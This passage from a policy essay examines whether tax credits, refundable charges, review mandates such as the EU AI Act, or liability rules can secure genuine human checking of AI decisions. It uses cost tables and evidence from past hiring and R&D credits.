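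Definitions are a problem in nearly all the proposals. The Warner bill doesn't explain how to measure the 20 percent of a data centre that works on AI, and the Wyden plan exempts "internet infrastructure" without defining it. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks, "What counts as one robot?" A credit for reviewers would have the same problem. Employers already report every worker's wages, so a general payroll tax cut is easy to administer. But a cut for reviewers alone would require firms to record how many hours a clerk spent checking AI and how many answering the telephone, which payroll returns don't show.

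Companies could avoid some of these taxes more easily than others by moving abroad. Lautz and colleagues warn that the Warner and Wyden proposals could drive data centres overseas, since neither covers foreign ones. A token tax is harder to avoid by moving servers, because Irwin and colleagues would collect it where customers use the AI. With a review credit, the reviewers' jobs might move instead. A one-third credit limited to US workers would cut the cost of a domestic review to $2.15, still well above the $1.25 for a reviewer in Costa Rica. If the credit also covered reviewers abroad, the treasury would pay 42 cents towards each foreign review. Voters might dislike that, although a foreign reviewer who catches the same errors protects American suppliers just as well.

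Some harms may not suit a tax or a credit. Faivre and Cen think that violations of people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for taxation. Human review of hiring and lending decisions is supposed to catch errors like these. A lender could pay a tax and leave its decisions unreviewed, but a law requiring review would not allow that.

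## Could a subsidy buy real checking and not just a nominal reviewer?

A tax authority can count reviewers and their hours, but it can't easily tell whether they read the cases they approved. A firm could report wages accurately on its payroll returns and log the time of every approval even if its reviewers caught no errors.

### What a firm gains from unread approvals

Suppose a reviewer can either check an invoice properly in four minutes, catching 60 percent of errors, or approve it in ten seconds and catch none. The table applies the decision rule at a 1 percent error rate and shows the firm's gain or loss per invoice compared with no review. As before, each error that gets through costs the firm $400 and a supplier $200.

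| Policy | Ten-second approval | Four-minute review | What the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −13¢ | −83¢ | No review |
| Credit for one third of review costs | −9¢ | +25¢ | Four-minute review |
| $1.08 charge per case, refunded after review | +94¢ | +25¢ | Ten-second approval |
| Law requiring a person to approve every case | −13¢ | −83¢ | Ten-second approval |
| Firm must compensate suppliers in full | −13¢ | +37¢ | Four-minute review |

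The refunded charge does little to encourage careful review because the firm recovers the same $1.08 for a quick approval. With the charge, the firm would review carefully only at error rates above 1.29 percent, barely below the 1.35 percent threshold without it. The charge would lower the threshold to 0.90 percent if nobody cheated by passing off quick approvals as reviews.

The credit does better because it pays for time, so a ten-second approval earns only about four cents. But the firm can give the reviewer something else to do in the same paid hours. It then keeps the reviewer if

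p × d × L + value of the other work > (1 − credit rate) × cost of the time

The credit can make it profitable to employ a reviewer who finds almost nothing. Suppose a clerk answers customer emails while clicking through invoices and catches 1 percent of the errors. Four minutes of the clerk's time costs $3.23, or $2.15 after the credit. The checking saves the firm 4 cents. If the emails are worth $2.20, the firm gains 9 cents by employing the clerk, whereas without the credit it would lose 99 cents.

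### How firms responded to similar tax breaks

China's InnoCom programme gave firms a strong reason to relabel their spending. From 2008, a company could pay corporate tax at 15 percent instead of 25 if its research spending reached 3, 4 or 6 percent of sales, depending on its size, and it met some looser conditions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that many firms reported research spending just above their threshold. These firms' other administrative costs dropped at the same point, which suggests that they had relabelled ordinary office costs as research. Using a model, the researchers estimate that firms relabelled 24.2 percent of reported research spending on average, with a range from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth.

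Other work is probably even easier to relabel as checking than as research, because the same clerk may enter, check and file invoices within an hour. If firms relabelled the same share of their review costs, the one-third credit would cost the treasury $9.81 per extra review, up from $7.45 in the earlier example.

Chen and colleagues also compared InnoCom with an open credit like the American one, using the ratio of tax revenue lost to real research gained, so a lower figure is better. The ratio is about 2.5 for InnoCom. For the open credit, it is 0.15 if no firms relabel, but 4.13 if they relabel about as much as under InnoCom. Relabelling is likely to be easier under an open credit because tax officials must spread their audits over every claimant, while InnoCom firms apply individually and undergo a special audit. In the model, the open credit matches InnoCom only if relabelling falls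 to about 14 percent.

A credit can also achieve nothing even when every claim is honest. The Work Opportunity Tax Credit usually paid US employers up to $2,400 for hiring someone from a disadvantaged group, such as people with felony records. *The Limits of Targeted Hiring Subsidies* (Jain, Mommaerts and Weaver, 2026) found no effect on hiring, earnings or retention in Wisconsin records. *The Soon-To-Expire Work Opportunity Tax Credit Has Not Been Working* (Looney and Patel) reports that 97 percent of the benefits went to firms for workers they would have employed anyway. Half of Wisconsin's credits went to 48 large firms. Such firms hired as usual, then searched their files for anyone who qualified.

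Other studies, cited by the Cato Institute, are more favorable to the credit and found employment gains of 2 to 7 percentage points among the target groups. But Cato also cites a summary that put the windfall to employers at 63 to 96 percent of the credit's cost. The credit cost about $2 billion a year and expired in December 2025. Maxwell School's *Does the Work Opportunity Tax Credit Help Workers?* (2026) reported in March that lawmakers from both parties wanted to expand it.

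Jain and colleagues suggest that the hiring subsidy failed because employers, fearing lawsuits, avoided asking applicants whether they qualified, and because the managers who made hiring decisions responded little to it. The second problem could easily recur with reviewers, since a tax department could claim a review credit from old timesheets without the manager who decides whether to keep the reviewer ever hearing about it.

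A French hiring credit had more success during the 2009 recession. In *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits*, Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon (2017) found that it raised employment, largely because it was unexpected, temporary and aimed at jobs with rigid wages. They estimate that a permanent credit would have cost much more per job where wages could adjust. A standing credit for human review would be neither unexpected nor temporary.

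An earlier paper on the same policy, *Do Hiring Credits Work in Recessions?* (2014), suggests a way to cut the windfall. Paying only firms whose employment shrank by less than 1 percent, or grew, would have created about four times as many jobs for the same money, if as many firms had taken part. A review credit could use a lower threshold. If officials expected firms to halve their spending on review, they could pay only for spending above half of last year's level. They would have to predict the decline correctly, though, and AI makes that hard.

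### The Employee Retention Credit

Congress created the Employee Retention Credit to keep people employed during the COVID-19 pandemic. It paid out about $283 billion, more than triple the estimate made when Congress extended it in 2021, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Closes Out $283 Billion in Employee Retention Credit Claims* (2026). Most of the refunds went out in 2022 or later, after unemployment had returned to its pre-pandemic level.

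GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2026), a report by Congress's auditing agency, describes how little the IRS asked of claimants. An employer could qualify if a government order had suspended its business or if its sales had fallen far enough, but the IRS didn't ask about either on the tax return. Until July 2025 the IRS also had no power to charge its usual 20 percent penalty for an excessive claim, so promoters could tell employers that they risked nothing by claiming. One IRS filter flagged 96,653 employers that might have used the same wages to claim from another relief programme, and the IRS picked 652 of them for examination.

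The IRS never estimated how much of the $283 billion was improper. In 2024 it analysed more than 1 million claims worth over $86 billion. It put 10 to 20 percent of them in its highest-risk group and found an unacceptable level of risk in another 60 to 70 percent. These claims were probably worse than average, because employers had filed them during a wave of aggressive marketing.

A tax credit for human review would be harder to police than one based on sales, because an examiner can look up a restaurant's sales for 2020, but no record will show whether a clerk read an invoice last March.

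### A hiring credit that worked

The California Competes Tax Credit shows that a subsidy for jobs can work when officials choose the firms and check on them. Companies say how much credit they need and how many people they will hire. On average, 82 of 284 applicants win in each round, mainly those that ask for the least relative to what they promise. Winners report every year, and the state can take the money back if they don't create the jobs within five years and keep them for another three.

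In *A Hiring Incentive that Works*, Neumark, Freedman and colleagues (2023) compared firms that narrowly won the credit with firms that narrowly missed it. Winning raised a firm's employment in California by about 30 percent within two years, or about half that on more cautious estimates. Each dollar of credit produced up to $5.66 in benefits. They attribute the success to the choice of firms and the threat of having to repay the credit, and warn against assuming that a much larger programme would do as well.

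A broader comparison of US states supports the point about repayment. Neumark and Grijalva, in *The Employment Effects of State Hiring Credits*, found that hiring credits seem to have raised employment when states could reclaim them. They also found signs that firms dismissed some workers and hired others to collect the credits.

California had a big advantage because it wanted jobs, which appear on a payroll. A government that wants errors caught has to measure something else, because a payroll only shows that reviewers were employed.

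### Paying for results

Paying a firm for each error its reviewer catches could make mistakes profitable. If the government paid $200 per caught error, the amount each catch saves a supplier, an additional AI error would bring the firm $200 if the reviewer caught it and cost the firm $400 if not. A firm that caught more than two thirds of its errors would therefore gain by using a worse AI system. It could also invent errors and collect the subsidy for catching them.

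Errors planted by an outside tester avoid this problem, because the firm can't increase their number. With about 100 planted errors a year, the tester could measure a reviewer's catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. If each error costs $10 to prepare and takes four minutes to review, the yearly cost is about $1,300, or 4 cents per ordinary review. The one-third credit for the same reviewer is worth $33,600 a year.

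The firm could still cheat by warning its reviewers of a test or sending suspicious-looking cases to its best reviewer. A reviewer who rejected everything would find every planted error, so the tester has to include correct cases and count false alarms. Planted cases are also harder to disguise in some kinds of work. For example, a false loan application needs an invented person with a credit history, rather than just the plausible supplier needed for a false invoice.

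The timing of the tests matters too, because a test at nine on Monday morning would miss both fatigue and boredom. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, cites a survey of 1,488 workers in which those doing a lot of AI oversight reported 12 percent more mental fatigue. He also warns that people can stop paying attention when they have too little to do.

Auditing a random sample of real cases avoids the need for disguise but costs far more, because errors are rare and a small sample contains too few of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a 100-item sample with only two defects, where missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. To find 100 real errors at a 2 percent error rate, an auditor would have to reread 5,000 invoices. At ten minutes each, that costs about $40,400, more than the credit itself. A firm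 with ten similar reviewers could share one audit among them, but it would then learn little about any individual. If the firm chooses and pays the auditor, it can also pick a lenient one.

A minimum time per case is easy to enforce because software records how long a file was open, but reviewers can easily evade it by opening the file and doing something else. It also wastes honest firms' time on easy cases. If an invoice needs one minute and the rule requires four, the review costs $2.42 more. The rule would also prohibit quick checks like those in the Scottish screening study.

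Another condition is that reviewers can overrule the system. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that stops the action. To tell them apart, a tester can plant a bad payment, have the reviewer reject it and see whether the money still goes out. A few such tests a year cost almost nothing, but they don't show how well the reviewer uses the power to intervene.

Requiring reviewers to overrule a certain share of cases would go too far. At a 1 percent error rate, a careful reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors and raises no false alarms overrules six cases in 1,000. A 2 percent quota would force that reviewer to reject 14 correct decisions as well. If each wrong rejection costs $400, the quota adds an average of $5.60 per case, which is more than the review itself costs.

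Clawback, or reclaiming the credit from firms that fail a test, works only if failures are likely to be detected. Under the 20 percent penalty that now applies to excessive payroll tax credit claims, a firm caught cheating repays $1.20 for every dollar it claimed, so it expects to lose money by cheating only if its chance of being caught is above 83 percent. The IRS examined fewer than 1 percent of the employers flagged by its filter for the retention credit. If it could test only 5 percent of firms, each one caught would have to repay 20 times its claim to cancel the expected gain from cheating. A firm might also close before repaying.

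These figures are a reason to prefer a small programme to an open credit. A government could let firms compete for a limited number of awards, as California does, then test all the winners with planted errors and reclaim the money from those that fail. The drawback is that most firms using AI would get nothing.

### Laws that require human review

A government can also require review. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or lending, to design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. This requirement was originally due to take effect in August 2026 for most of these systems. The EU's digital omnibus, a package of amendments to its technology laws, moves the date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

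Article 26 of the Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hallsworth therefore goes too far when he complains that the Act doesn't address overseers' skills, but he is right that their attention and motivation are much harder to secure by law. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, and regular practice without the AI so that reviewers keep their skills.

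American states are passing narrower laws. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) sorts them by how much they require of the reviewer. The weakest, such as a 2025 Virginia law on criminal justice decisions, require only some human involvement. Some bills drop the duty to disclose AI use once a person has reviewed the output, so a cursory look becomes what Khan calls an "escape clause". Stronger bills give workers the right to reject the AI's output. An early version of one California bill on critical infrastructure also banned performance targets that might push workers into accepting the AI's recommendations.

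Another California bill would require a person reviewing an AI recommendation about an employee to gather independent evidence. This would make it much harder to approve cases without reading them, but it could remove most of the saving from using AI. If gathering the evidence took ten minutes, as long as entering an invoice by hand, a review would cost $8.07 instead of $3.23. Some laws go further and reserve the decision for people. Texas, for example, bans the use of algorithms to deny healthcare benefits.

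Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that weak oversight rules can be worse than none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people often cannot do the oversight the policies require. The rules then make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for harm. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before adopting an algorithm.

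This criticism applies even more strongly to a subsidy. A firm that received a government credit for its reviewers could cite the credit as evidence that its AI was under control. The public would then pay for the false reassurance as well as suffer the errors. Green's remedy also suggests that a firm should have to pass a planted-error test before it receives any money.

### Making the firm pay for errors that get through

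With liability, the government doesn't need to count hours or define a reviewer, because the firm pays for missed errors and gains nothing from unread approvals. If the firm has to pay the supplier's $200, it keeps the reviewer until the AI's error rate falls to 0.90 percent, the same threshold as with an honestly claimed one-third credit. The firm can also switch to an AI checker if that prevents losses more cheaply. Damages are generally deductible in the same way as wages, so income tax doesn't usually weaken the incentive.

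But the firm pays only when victims notice the error, trace it and pursue a claim. A rejected job applicant may never learn that an AI system misread their application, and few suppliers will sue over $200. If suppliers recovered their losses from only half of the errors, a review at a 1 percent error rate would be worth $3.00 to the firm, and the firm would drop it. Liability also has to fall on the firm because a reviewer with 15 invoices an hour to check can't pay for the errors and has little control over the workload. Khan cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for workers who take the blame when a system fails.

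Compulsory insurance deals with firms that cause more harm than they can pay for. In the earlier example, a company with $2 million could cause $16 million of harm. If such errors occur in one case per million, the expected harm is $16 per case, and careful review prevents $9.60 of it for $3.23. An insured company gains from careful review only if the review lowers its premium.

An insurer therefore has to judge the quality of review, just as a tax authority would. It has a stronger reason to judge it well, because it loses its own money when it accepts sham review. It can also plant test errors and refuse to cover firms that miss them. But a fault in a widely used AI model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once and lead insurers to limit their cover.

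### When a tax measure adds something

A credit adds no checking if the law already requires the same review and regulators enforce it. A firm with 4,000 cases would then collect about $4,300 from the one-third credit without doing any extra reviews. Washington State, for example, will require a physician to review any algorithmic decision to deny a healthcare benefit, so a credit would pay insurers for reviews they have to do anyway.

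The case for a subsidy is stronger when the law sets a low minimum and the credit pays for exceeding it. Imagine that a two-minute review satisfies the law and catches 30 percent of errors, while a four-minute review catches 60 percent. The two extra minutes cost $1.61. At a 1 percent error rate, they save the firm $1.20 and suppliers 60 cents, so the firm won't pay for them even though the total saving of $1.80 exceeds the cost. A credit of one third of the extra cost, 54 cents, would make the longer review worthwhile for the firm by reducing its extra cost to $1.07. The government would have to tie the credit to the measured catch rate, because otherwise the firm could claim four minutes and keep doing two.

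A credit can also help where liability fails because the harm is too small or too well hidden for anyone to sue over. If it works through payroll tax, it can reach charities and non-profit hospitals that owe no income tax. According to GAO, such tax-exempt organisations account for about 10 percent of US employment.

A government could also pay for practice, which the law rarely requires. Having a clerk enter invoices without the AI for an hour a week costs $48.44, or about 8 cents per review, and the firm gets six invoices done in that hour.

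The government could subsidise the tests instead of the reviewers. A shared collection of 10,000 planted errors, at $10 each, would cost $100,000, about as much as a year's credit for three reviewers. Tax authorities, regulators and insurers could all use it, but they would have to keep replacing errors that reviewers had learned to recognise.
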